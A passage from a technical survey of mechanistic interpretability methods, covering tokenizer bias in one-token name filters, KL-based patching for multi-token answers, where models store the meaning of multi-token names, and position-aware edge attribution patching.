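Even at equal frequency and length, names associated with men had 3.36 times the odds of being one token in at least one tokenizer, compared with names associated with women. Names associated with Black voters had 0.42 times the odds of names associated with White voters, and names associated with Hispanic voters had 0.47 times. If a White-associated name has a 50% chance of being one token in at least one tokenizer, a Black-associated name of the same frequency and length has a chance of about 30%. Among the more frequent names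 with a clear association, 64.8% of White male names were one token in at least one tokenizer, but only 12.1% of Black female names were. Some of the gap that remains at equal frequency and length may still be a frequency effect, because the frequencies come from the voter register, and a name that is common in Florida can be rare in the text used to train a tokenizer.

An and Rudinger (2023, *Nichelle and Nancy*) had already found this pattern in 5,748 American first names, using BERT's tokenizer. Whether a name is one token also depends on the tokenizer. In their example, "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two in GPT-2, "N" and "ancy". GPT-2 probably splits it because they looked at the name without the space that comes before it in running text.

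The two best-known datasets select for word frequency in opposite directions. The indirect-object sentences contain only common names because researchers wanted single tokens, while the year prompts contain only the less common years because researchers wanted a split after the second digit. In both cases, how a word is tokenized is tied to how often it appeared in the model's training data, so a dataset with one token pattern offers little chance to study frequency separately.

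### Are one-token names typical of names?

The filter would do little harm if models handled longer names the same way as short ones. An and Rudinger tested this on BERT's behaviour, using multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations in which the right answer should not depend on the person's name. For each of 686 names, they recorded how often wrong answers containing a particular word, such as "violent", misled BERT. This gave every name a list of 736 rates, one for each word. They then took two groups of names, averaged three lists from each, and assigned every name to the group with the nearer average. If names made no difference, about half of these assignments would be correct.

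For most pairs of groups it was right nearly every time, including groups of the same race and gender whose names differ in the number of tokens. Race and gender also mattered when the number of tokens was the same. The results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa were similar but weaker. Names with more tokens also tend to be rarer, and An and Rudinger did not match the groups on frequency, so the test can't show whether the number of tokens or rarity was responsible.

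Nayeem and Rafiei did match on frequency. They formed 200 pairs in which one name is a single token in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B, and the other takes two or three tokens in each. The names in a pair have the same race and gender association and are matched on frequency, number of letters and a few other properties. Each name appears in a short text about a fellowship, a job, a medical assessment or a loan. At a middle layer, the researchers read off the probability the model gives to each of a set of adjectives and combined these into a score:

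S = Σₐ P(a) · wₐ

The weight wₐ measures how strongly an adjective expresses the quality in question. For the fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. Names that are a single token and names split into several tokens received systematically different scores in all eight race and gender groups, and gaps measured on one set of names predicted the gaps on new names.

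This is better evidence that the models represent split names differently, since it doesn't depend on the model's final answer and frequency is at least roughly equal within pairs. But Nayeem and Rafiei point out that they can't observe how often each name occurred in the models' training data, and they don't claim that the split itself causes the difference. Their interventions changed the internal state along the directions that the adjectives define, and this shifted later choices. That shows the directions matter, but it doesn't show whether the split causes the difference, because the interventions didn't change how a name was split.

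Using only names that are one token in every model doesn't make the models comparable in every respect. Nayeem and Rafiei compared how 17 models arrange the input vectors of 7,460 shared one-token names. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement, pairs of models from the same family averaged 0.69 and pairs from different families averaged 0.54.

Neither study looked for a circuit, so names split into several tokens may still pass through the same attention heads as "Mary" and "John" once the model has combined the pieces. Whether they do depends partly on where the model stores such names. There is more direct evidence that length matters for numbers, but getting it required a way to score answers longer than one token.

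### Reading only the first token

The easiest way to score a long answer is to look only at its first token. This works if the competing answers begin with different tokens. In Llama-3, the years from 1730 to 1739 all begin with "173". If a war began in 1732 and any later year counts as a correct end date, that token starts seven correct answers and three wrong ones, and its logit doesn't show which of them the model would go on to write. Names can have the same problem. The first token of "Emilee" doesn't distinguish it from any other name whose first token is "Emi".

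In arithmetic, whether the first token is enough depends on the sum. Patching the carry to 0 changes the answer to 17 + 25 from 42 to 32, so the first token changes even in Gemma-2, which writes one digit per token. For 77 + 64, the answer changes from 141 to 131, but the first digit is 1 in both, so a researcher who reads only Gemma-2's first token would conclude that the patch had no effect.

Mueller and colleagues avoid this by letting the model write as many tokens as the correct answer has digits and checking for an exact match. The score is easy to understand, but it records only success or failure, so a patch that raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 40% may leave it unchanged. The method also stops the model at the correct answer's length, so a model that would have written 421 gets credit for 42.

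Comparing two one-token answers also ignores everything else the model might write. Llama-3.1 gives the right name in 71% of MIB's indirect-object sentences when it can choose any token, and in 100% when the comparison covers only the two names. The logit difference between them therefore can't show why the model sometimes prefers a different word.

### Comparing every token of the answer

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, notes that almost all of the literature deals with one-token outputs, and proposes two measures for longer ones. Both compare the model's probabilities before and after a patch. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions P and Q are identical and grows as they differ:

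KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Next-token patching applies this at every step of the answer. Write p for the prompt, t*₁ to t*ₙ for the tokens of the correct answer, P for the original model and P′ for the patched one:

NextToken(p) = KL( P[t₁ | p] ‖ P′[t₁ | p] ) + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ KL( P[tᵢ | p, t*₁…t*ᵢ₋₁] ‖ P′[tᵢ | p, t*₁…t*ᵢ₋₁] )

At each step, both models see the correct tokens up to that point, whatever they would have written themselves. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of whole answers:

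JointToken(p) = KL( P[t₁…tₙ | p] ‖ P′[t₁…tₙ | p] )

For two tokens, this equals the divergence at the first token plus the average divergence at the second, taken over all the first tokens the original model might write.

An invented example shows how next-token and joint-token patching differ. The correct answer is 42, which takes two tokens. The original model starts with 4 with a probability of 0.9 and with 3 with a probability of 0.1. After the patch, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the divergence at the first token is 0.226. Suppose the patch changes nothing about what follows a 4, but changes what follows a 3. The tokens 2 and 8 were equally likely there before the patch and have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 after it, a divergence of 0.511. Next-token patching misses this change because it always continues from the correct 4, so it gives 0.226. Joint-token patching includes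 the change, weighted by the original 0.1 probability of a 3, and gives 0.277.

The more complete measure is often impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a three-token answer has 2.5 billion possible two-token beginnings, so the researcher has to estimate the average from samples. Next-token patching needs only the correct beginning, and Sun used it for the arithmetic experiments. Unlike the logit difference, both measures are also affected by changes that don't alter the relative scores of two candidate answers.

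Sun applied next-token patching to addition in Gemma-2-2B, one of the models that MIB left out of its arithmetic circuits. The two numbers had one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. The token count of each number is constant within a combination, so Sun kept their layout fixed inside each experiment and varied it between experiments. For each combination, he estimated the importance of each of the model's more than 79,000 connections, then compared the rankings.

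If Gemma-2 added all numbers the same way, the rankings should be similar. With a rank correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for "similar", they fell into about five groups. In some, the two numbers were equal in length or one digit apart. In others, the first number was longer, the second was longer, or the second had a single digit. The order of the numbers also affected accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. An eight-digit number plus a two-digit number has the same answer in either order, so answer length can't explain that difference.

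The count of five groups depends on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 combinations form a single group, which suggests that they share a core of components, and above about 0.6 the number of groups rises steeply. But a separate analysis without a threshold found the same groupings, so some difference between long and short numbers seems real. MIB's one- and two-digit numbers cover four of the 64 combinations. A circuit found using those four may share its core with the others and still leave out parts that matter for longer numbers.

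Some answers have no single correct wording, such as a model's explanation of its reasoning. For these, Sun compares a run containing a response the model wrote itself with a run that has padding tokens in its place. The padding gives both runs the same length, so the method still matches their positions one by one.

### Circuits for whole strings

Another approach scores no patches one at a time. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, let an optimiser choose the circuit by comparing complete outputs. They trained a small transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of artificial symbols, for example by reversing them. They then froze the model and gave every neuron in its attention and MLP outputs a mask value m between 0 and 1:

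z ← m · z_input + (1 − m) · z_average, with m = σ(β · s)

A neuron with m = 1 keeps its value z on the current input, and a neuron with m = 0 takes its average value over the dataset. Training adjusts a number s for each neuron, and the sigmoid function σ converts it to a mask value m = σ(βs) between 0 and 1. β rises during training until nearly every m is close to 0 or 1. For s = 0.5, for example, m is 0.62 when β is 1 and above 0.9999 when β is 20. The training loss measures how far the masked model's output probabilities are from the full model's. It also includes the sum of all mask values, which favors small circuits.

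Mondorf and colleagues first tried the method on transformers whose correct circuits they knew, because a compiler had built them from short programs. It recovered every neuron. On the trained model, they counted an answer as correct only if the whole string matched:

| Operation | Neurons kept | Full model correct | Circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the string | 13% | 100% | 99% |
| Copy it and double the last symbol | 15% | 100% | 93% |
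| Write it twice | 20% | 94% | 86% |
| Reverse it | 16% | 99% | 96% |
| Swap first and last symbol | 16% | 100% | 94% |
| Move first symbol to the end | 16% | 99% | 95% |
| Join two strings | 34% | 85% | 75% |
| Join them in reverse order | 39% | 83% | 73% |
| Delete the first of two strings | 28% | 98% | 97% |
| Delete the second | 16% | 100% | 92% |

They also measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing output probabilities token by token. Each circuit scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on its own operation. The two measures can give different results because small errors add up over a long answer. If each token is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 82% of 20-token answers are entirely right.

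An average over tokens can also hide a complete failure. Mondorf and colleagues tested the copying circuit on an operation that copies a string and doubles its last symbol. The circuit scored 0.74 for faithfulness but got no string entirely right, because the one token that distinguishes the two operations comes at the end. On the operation that swaps the first and last symbols, the copying circuit scored 0.64 over all tokens but 0.01 over the tokens where the two operations produce different symbols. Any score for long answers needs such a check, because two competing answers may share most of their tokens.

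The method works for outputs of any length because the mask doesn't refer to positions. Each neuron is either in the circuit or out of it for the whole string, and its replacement value is the same at every position. The mask therefore can't show where in the string a neuron matters. The method also doesn't guarantee that the circuit includes everything the model uses, and Mondorf and colleagues have so far applied it only to this small model and its artificial strings.

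## Where does a model keep the meaning of a name that spans several tokens?

When a name takes several tokens, a researcher who wants to patch the model's representation of a landmark or company has to choose one token or patch them all. Most choose the last token, which is the first position where the whole name is available. Language models process text from left to right, so the activations at "Space" in "Space Needle" cannot yet reflect the landmark, since the next word might be "Station". Experiments since 2022 show that whether the model stores the meaning at the last token depends on the name and the layer.

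### The origin of the last-token convention

The convention goes back largely to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL 1,000 prompts about facts it knew, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and used a method they call causal tracing. It compares three runs. The clean run processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every internal state. The corrupted run adds random noise to the input vectors of all the subject's tokens. The third run repeats the corruption but restores one clean vector, at one layer l and one position t. The indirect effect of that vector is:

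IE(l, t) = P(answer | noise, with the vector at (l, t) restored) − P(answer | noise)

The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run, and the noise lowered it by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single layer-15 vector at the last subject token recovered 8.7 of those points on average.

Because the subjects differed in length, Meng and colleagues averaged their results separately for the first subject token, the middle ones, the last one and the later parts of the prompt. Effects were low at the first and middle subject tokens, but they peaked at the last subject token in the middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. The peak at the last subject token came mostly from MLPs. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

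Some names differed from the average. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi", and for Madame de Montesson's place of death it was "Madame". In some prompts, no subject token stood out. An early token could be decisive because it determines the answer, as "Windows" nearly does for the manufacturer. A question about the player's release date might well depend on a later token.

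Part of the peak may also come from the noise, as Zhang and Nanda's comparison with matched replacements suggests. Still, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern from causal tracing with noise in a different kind of model, with an early site at the last subject token in all four models tested. Masked diffusion models fill in masked tokens and can usually draw on text from both sides, so left-to-right processing may not be the only reason for the pattern.

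### How word pieces become a word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the last token's state represents the complete word. They took 10,000 real words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the same tokens. A classifier then labelled each state in Llama-2-7B as word or nonword by comparing it with the most similar known examples. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier reached 89% using the last token's state at layer 13, but only 61% using the second-to-last token's state.

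They then inserted the last token's state as X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". If this one vector represents the whole word, the model should write out all of the word's tokens. It did so for 64% of multi-token words when the vector came from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector let the model write out the word. The representations of those words may stay spread over several tokens, or the model may be unable to use their middle-layer vectors as input.

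Another experiment shows that the model uses the assembled word. Kaplan and colleagues split one-token country names in two and asked the model for each country's capital. Accuracy was 95% with the intact names and 88% with the split ones. It fell to 41% when they removed the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, which occurred in about 5% of layers. It fell only to 74% when they removed the same number of random MLP outputs.

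Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, have since traced step by step how a model assembles a word from its pieces. They took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama-2-7B and split them artificially, so that the unsplit word could serve as a reference. They measured canonicity, the cosine similarity near the end of the network between the state at the last piece and the state of the unsplit word. A value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way. Some splits work much better than others, with "po|or" scoring 0.91 and "err|or" only 0.48.

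These two splits end in the same token, so any difference at that token must come from the earlier one. Busigin and Pinter patched from the successful split into the failed one and measured how far the final state moved toward "poor". Before layer 1 (counting from zero), patching at the last token had no effect, because that position did not yet contain anything from the first token. Replacing the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap on average across 6,409 such pairs.

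They also used pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", each split after "fo". The attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. Kaplan and colleagues had described the combining step as retrieving a word from an inner lexicon. But when Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP output from zero to its normal size, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without the jump that a simple lookup would produce.

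Words split into more tokens need more layers. For two-token splits, the state at the last piece closes 80% of the gap by layer 2. When the pairs differ only in the first piece, three-token splits reach that point at layer 5 and six-token splits at layer 6. The middle pieces pass information along to the last piece. Replacing their states with those from the failed split lowered canonicity at the last piece by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words.

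The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but at different depths. Models that encode relative positions with rotary embeddings, as Llama does, closed 80% of the gap within 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, took 5 to 10 layers.

A layer that works for one-token names can therefore be too early for longer ones. A one-token name is complete before the first layer, while a five-token name in Llama-2-7B is still incomplete at layer 2. Busigin and Pinter could not test words that always take several tokens, because these have no one-token version to compare with. Most names that the one-token filter excludes are words like these.

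### Do the pieces remain at the last token?

A model can assemble a word without keeping a record of its spelling at the last token. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the states of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B over 428,000 tokens of varied text. Each probe took the state at one token and predicted either that token, a specific one of the three before it, or the next one.

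They tested the probes on the subjects of factual prompts that the models answered correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama-2-7B. At the last token of a subject, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell steeply in the early layers. It fell much less at the first and middle tokens. The last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia showed the same drop. For one-token subjects, however, the probes could recover the preceding token almost every time, so a dataset of one-token names doesn't show this drop.

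A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the model may keep it in a form that the probe cannot read. Feucht and colleagues also tried to use erasure to find the units that the model itself treats as words. For a run of n tokens from p to q, their score is:

ψ = [ δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ ± δ(t, i) ] / (1 + 2n), with t from p to q and i = −2, −1

Here δ(t, i) is the drop, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t assigns to the true token at t + i. The sign is plus if that token is inside the run and minus if it is outside. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 runs for Llama-2-7B. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities, but they covered only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles. With Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the runs were words or entities. Researchers themselves still have to mark where names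 begin and end.

*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It trains a vector that makes the model write out a name from the state at the name's last token. In Phi-2, this reproduced 93% of names exactly with context but only 64% without it. The paper concludes that the last token does not, in general, store the entire mention. Both studies are about spelling, though, and a state can be enough to recall where the Space Needle is without encoding every token of its name.

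### Separate routes for meaning and spelling

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models use the last token and the individual pieces for different purposes. Their prompts contain a series of random tokens followed by a name, then the same random tokens again, so that the model can copy the name. In a corrupted version, other random tokens replace the whole first half. They patched each attention head's output from the intact prompt into the corrupted one, just before the name was due to begin again, and measured how much this raised the probability of the name's second token, one step later. A head that raises this probability probably carries the whole name. A parallel test with random tokens in place of names identified the heads that carry only the next token.

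The token heads and the concept heads hardly overlap. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads attend to "ane". Over many prompts, a head's score for copying names correlated at 0.44 with its attention to the end of the name. Its score for copying single tokens correlated at 0.63 with its attention to the next token to be copied.

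Feucht and colleagues then knocked out each group of heads. Without the concept heads, the model became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy text. Without the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. Either group was enough for copying ordinary English words. The results were similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B but less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

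When words are one token long, attention patterns cannot distinguish concept heads from token heads, because the next token is also the end of the next word. With longer names, if a researcher patches only the last token, the concept heads may promote the new name while the token heads still promote the first token of the old one. The effect could then look weak even if the patch has replaced the meaning completely.

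### An effect one token before the end

*What's in a Name?* measured each token of a drug name separately, using 168 length-matched prompt sets that cover 56 drug-name endings. In the main test, the base prompt contains a wholly invented name, such as "dimiglimto", and the source prompt contains the same invented stem with a real ending, such as "dimicillin". Each patch copies one vector from the source prompt into the base prompt. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the strong effects were at the last token of the name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers.

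A third model, Meditron3, is a medical version of Qwen2.5-7B. The study patched it only on multiple-choice questions that ask what a drug is, because in open-ended questions this model accepted almost any name as a real drug. The effect is the change in the probability of the definition that fits the ending:

| Position | Layer with the largest effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First name token | 1 | +0.004 |
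| Middle name tokens | 0 | +0.023 |
| Second-to-last name token | 3 | +0.086 |
| Last name token | 4 | +0.176 |
| Last token of the prompt | 25 | +0.273 |

Patching the second-to-last token has almost half the effect of patching the last one. An ending such as "-cillin" can take more than one token, so the second-to-last token may contain part of it. The effect at the second-to-last token also peaks one layer earlier, which fits the relays that Busigin and Pinter describe. The two effects probably overlap, since a patch at the second-to-last token in layer 3 can still change the last token in layer 4. Patching both tokens at once would show how much they overlap.

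The study also ran DAS at the last name token in OLMo-3 to find a single direction that controls whether the model accepts an invented drug. In the best layers, 7 to 10, swapping along this direction removed about 85% of the KL divergence from the source's answer probabilities, but it changed the model's top answer to the source's in only 45% of cases. A researcher looking only at top answers would conclude that much less of the variable is at this token.

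### The right position depends on the layer

Even in a fixed sentence, as with the indirect objects, the best position to patch changes from early to late layers. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, used short prompts such as "The capital of France is" and took states from the same prompt about another country, such as Japan. A patch succeeds if the answer changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo". Across four models and 83 test cases from eight kinds of prompts, the two positions gave opposite results:

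| Patched position | Early and middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Entity ("France") | 90–100% | 2–4% |
| Last token of the prompt ("is") | about 2.4% | 88–97% |

The switch from the subject to the final token came at layers 18 to 20 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20 to 22 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, 24 to 26 of 32 in Phi-2, and around layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. The position function must therefore take the layer as a second input, π(x, l). *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports the same switch in pairs of active and passive sentences.

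A successful patch at the very first layers is weak evidence of where the model stores the entity. If the entity is one token, replacing its input vector has the same effect as typing another word, so the patch is bound to work. Its continued success through more than half of the network is more informative.

A patch at the last token of the prompt can also move one variable without another. Agarwal combined a base prompt about the capital of France with a source prompt about the official language of Japan. In the middle layers, the patched model tended to answer "French", so the patch had moved the relation but not the country. In the late layers, it tended to answer "Japanese". The last token may already hold the answer in those layers, since even unrelated sources overwrote the output in 92% to 97% of cases at the most affected layers.

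### What a last-token patch can miss

A patch at the last token of a name can move all, part or none of a variable. It moves the whole variable if the model has assembled the name by the patched layer and later layers read it only from that position. It may move only part if the model also uses the name's earlier tokens, as the token heads do. It moves none of the variable if the layer is too early or too late, or if an earlier word such as "Windows" has already determined the answer.

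An average over many names can hide these differences. Suppose half the names in a dataset have two tokens and half have five, and a researcher patches the last token at layer 3. If the patch works for 90% of the short names and 20% of the long ones, the interchange intervention accuracy is 55%. A variable that is only weakly present in every name could give the same score. Reporting accuracy separately for each name length and layer would distinguish the two cases.

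When a prompt contains two names, it also matters which one the researcher patches. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) asks models whether two names in different scripts refer to the same entity. The model can attend to both names only from the second one onward. With Marathi names, patching the second name changed the decision score by 4.79, and by 3.78 with the names in reverse order. Patching the first name changed it by at most 0.42 in every language and order tested.

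### Patching every token of the name

To patch a whole span, the researcher replaces the vectors at all of the name's tokens in one layer. For a name of k tokens that starts at position a in the base and at position b in the source, this means:

h_base(l, a + j) ← h_source(l, b + j), for j = 0, …, k − 1

A span patch moves everything that the name's token positions hold at layer l. It does not move information that attention has already carried to later tokens, so it can also fail if applied at too late a layer. Before the first layer, patching the span is equivalent to replacing the name in the prompt, so it must succeed if the prompts differ only in the name. Success in the early layers is therefore not evidence that the model treats the name as a unit.

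A span patch is most informative alongside patches of its parts at the same layer:

| Last token alone | Other name tokens alone | Whole span | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Works | Later layers read the variable from the last token |
| Fails | Works | Works | The earlier tokens still determine the variable |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The variable is spread over the name |
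| Fails | Fails | Fails | The information has moved on, or the hypothesis is wrong |

Replacing several vectors also disturbs the network more than replacing one, so span patches need controls. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) sets out three controls for patches between matched versions of a problem. The first patches the span with its own activations, which should change nothing unless the procedure is faulty. The second uses activations from an unrelated problem, to check whether the source's content matters. The third patches an unrelated span of the same length, to check whether the name's position matters. The original patch counts as strong evidence only if it has a larger effect than all three controls.

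Patching a single layer sometimes has too little effect, even at the right token positions. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, single-layer patches moved the score but rarely changed the answer, while patches across a band of middle layers often changed it. Similarly, Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers at a time because restoring a single layer had almost no effect. Patching more layers makes an effect easier to detect but locates it less precisely.

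### When the two names differ in length

A span patch needs the name to have the same number of tokens, k, in both prompts. If the source name has four tokens and the base name has two, the simplest solution is to copy the state at the source name's last token to the base name's last token. This works best in layers where the model has assembled both names but has not yet moved the result to other positions. The base name's first token keeps its original state, which later layers can still use.

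Researchers can also align the names from the right and copy the states of as many tokens as the shorter name has. With a four-token source and a two-token base, this copies the states of the source's third and fourth tokens. Once the model has assembled the name, the fourth token's state may represent all of it, but before then the patch leaves out the first half. With a two-token source and a four-token base, the base name's first two tokens remain unpatched. Researchers can overwrite their states with averages, but then have to check that the averages don't affect the answer.

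Moving a vector to a different position can itself also affect the result. GPT-2 adds a position vector to every token's embedding at the input, so a state copied from position 4 to position 6 still contains traces of position 4. Researchers could measure this effect separately by copying the state between prompts that have the same name at different positions.

If the shorter name is a single token, a researcher could split it artificially to match the longer one, but would have to check each split against the intact name before using it. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama-2-7B treats "ad|vanced" almost like the unsplit word, with continuations such as "technology". After "advance|d", however, it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the final "d" began a new word.

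The safest comparison uses names with equal token counts, but even these may not line up within the sentence. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses five-word sentence openings and requires every word boundary to fall at the same token position in both members of a pair. Two openings with the same number of tokens can fail this test, for example if one has a longer noun and the other a longer verb. This rule, together with checks on the model's answers and on the accuracy of the reconstructed states, left 252 of 1,984 pairs. For names that don't pass such a filter, some methods learn which token of the name to patch.

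## How can a circuit be found when sentences differ in length?

Most automatic methods for finding circuits handle differences in length by ignoring position. They score every connection between two components (an edge) at each token, add up each edge's scores over the sentence, and keep the edges with the highest totals. The sentences can have any length because the totals aren't tied to particular positions. But the resulting circuit includes an edge either at every token or at none, and the totals can rank important edges too low.

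*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each edge from a gradient, sorts the edges by absolute score, and keeps the top k. For some tasks, a circuit without positions explains very little. *InversionView* (2024), which presents a method for reading information from activations, discusses a model that counts how often a character occurs in a string. The relevant characters can be anywhere, so a circuit that only links embeddings, heads and MLPs doesn't show how the model arrives at the count. A researcher could find a separate circuit for each string, but would need a lot of computation and would still have to work out what the circuits have in common.

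### Two ways a sum can mislead

Haklay and colleagues illustrate two errors with three edges and two positions:

| Edge | Example 1: position 1 | Position 2 | Sum | Example 2: position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | **0** | 2 | 0 | **2** |
| B | 1 | 3 | **4** | 1.5 | 1.5 | **3** |
| C | −10 | 12 | **2** | 1 | 1.5 | **2.5** |

In the first example, edge A has by far the largest effects, but it ranks last because they have opposite signs and cancel. In the second, A has the largest single effect but ranks last because B and C have moderate effects at both positions. Taking absolute values before adding would fix the first ranking but not the second.

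Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on the indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 small. Their reference ranking adds absolute scores over all positions and sentences, so nothing can cancel. To measure cancellation, they compared it with a ranking that adds the signed scores within each sentence before taking absolute values. To measure overestimation of edges with many small effects, they compared it with a ranking that uses only each edge's largest absolute score in a sentence. The percentages give the share of top edges in one ranking that are missing from the other:

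| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The controls apply the same ranking method to three different subsets of the data. Among the top 1% of edges, about one in six depends on how the researcher adds up the scores, which is well above the variation between subsets.

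These differences don't show which ranking is better. The signed sum is the linear estimate of the effect of patching an edge at all positions at once. If edge A's scores of +100 and −100 really offset each other, patching A everywhere changes nothing and a sum of 0 is correct, even though A has an effect at both positions. Researchers have to compare the circuits produced by separate and summed scores to decide whether separate scores are worth having.

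The amount of cancellation also depends on the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the start of an earlier sequence reappears and the model has to supply the next token. Adding signed scores over positions lost 7–13% of the total absolute score. This isn't directly comparable with the 17.1% above, because it measures lost score rather than misplaced edges. There was also less to cancel, because only five positions had nonzero scores, and the last one held 64–74% of the total. Scoring positions separately showed that the models use the same edges at slightly different positions for rare and common tokens. The difference was only one or two percentage points of the score, but it was statistically clear in all five models.

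### Scoring an edge at each position

Haklay and colleagues propose position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which gives every component a separate copy at each token position and scores the edges between these copies. For two components at the same position, PEAP uses the linear estimate from ordinary edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the first component's output by the gradient ∇M of the output measure M. If the component's output changes by 0.5 in some direction, and M rises by 2 per unit in that direction, the estimated effect is 1.

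The choice of M matters because the method uses its gradient. Syed and colleagues point out that the KL divergence from the unpatched model doesn't work. It is at its minimum of 0 before any patching, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores 0. They use task-specific measures instead, and PEAP mostly uses logit differences.

This estimate doesn't cover information that moves between tokens, because that happens inside an attention head. For a head at position t, the output is:

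z_t = W_O · softmax(q_t K_tᵀ / √d) V_t

K_t and V_t hold the keys and values of all positions up to t, d is the length of a key, and W_O maps the result back into the residual stream. PEAP gives the head three edges from each position t′ up to t:

- The value edge replaces the value vector at t′ with the source's. The attention weights stay the same.
- The key edge replaces the key at t′. This changes how well t′ matches the query, and the softmax then shifts the weights on all positions.
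- The query edge replaces the query at t, but only where it meets the key at t′. The matches with all other positions keep the original query.

For each edge, PEAP computes the head's new output z*_t and estimates the effect as (z*_t − z_t) · ∇M, now taking the gradient at the head's output.

An invented example helps compare the three edges. A head at the last token attends to the indirect object and to the second mention of the subject. The matches are 2 and 0, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. For simplicity, each value is a single number, 1 for the indirect object and −1 for the subject, and W_O changes nothing. The output is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The gradient is 3.

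| Edge from the indirect object | What the patch changes | New weights | New output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Value from 1 to 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | −0.12 | −2.64 |
| Key | Match from 2 to 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | −2.28 |
| Query | Match from 2 to 1 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.46 | −0.90 |

The new weights come from the actual softmax, so PEAP uses the linear estimate only for the step from the head's output to M. It can also distinguish a head that copies different content from one that attends to a different position.

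Treating positions separately makes the graph much larger. In a 15-token sentence, a head has 120 pairs of positions and therefore 360 attention edges. For the indirect-object sentences that name the indirect object first, the whole graph averages about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. Patching every edge one at a time would take far too long, so the method needs an estimate.

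Haklay and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the logits at the last token, because keeping only the edges with the highest scores could leave fragments that don't connect the input to the output. At each step, they add the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. They stop at a chosen number of edges and remove any component that has no path from the input. An edge with a high score can still be missing if the edges that would connect it to the logits score too low to be added.

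### Labelled spans in place of positions

PEAP on its own can average scores over examples only when they are fully aligned, so that each position has the same role in every example. Haklay and colleagues extend it to other datasets with a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that cover the whole prompt. Their hand-written schema for the indirect-object sentences has nine spans. Five are the single-token roles from the original study of this task, and the other four cover the rest of the prompt. In the standard example, "to the store," is a four-token span and "gave a drink" is a three-token span.

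The schema defines an abstract graph with one position per span, as if the model were reading a nine-token sentence. An abstract edge e connects a component in one span to a component in the same or a later span. In a particular sentence x, it stands for a set f(x, e), which contains every real edge between those two components that starts in the first span and ends in the second. Its score is the sum over that set, averaged over the dataset D:

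g(e) = (1/|D|) · Σₓ Σ₍e′ in f(x, e)₎ gₓ(e′)

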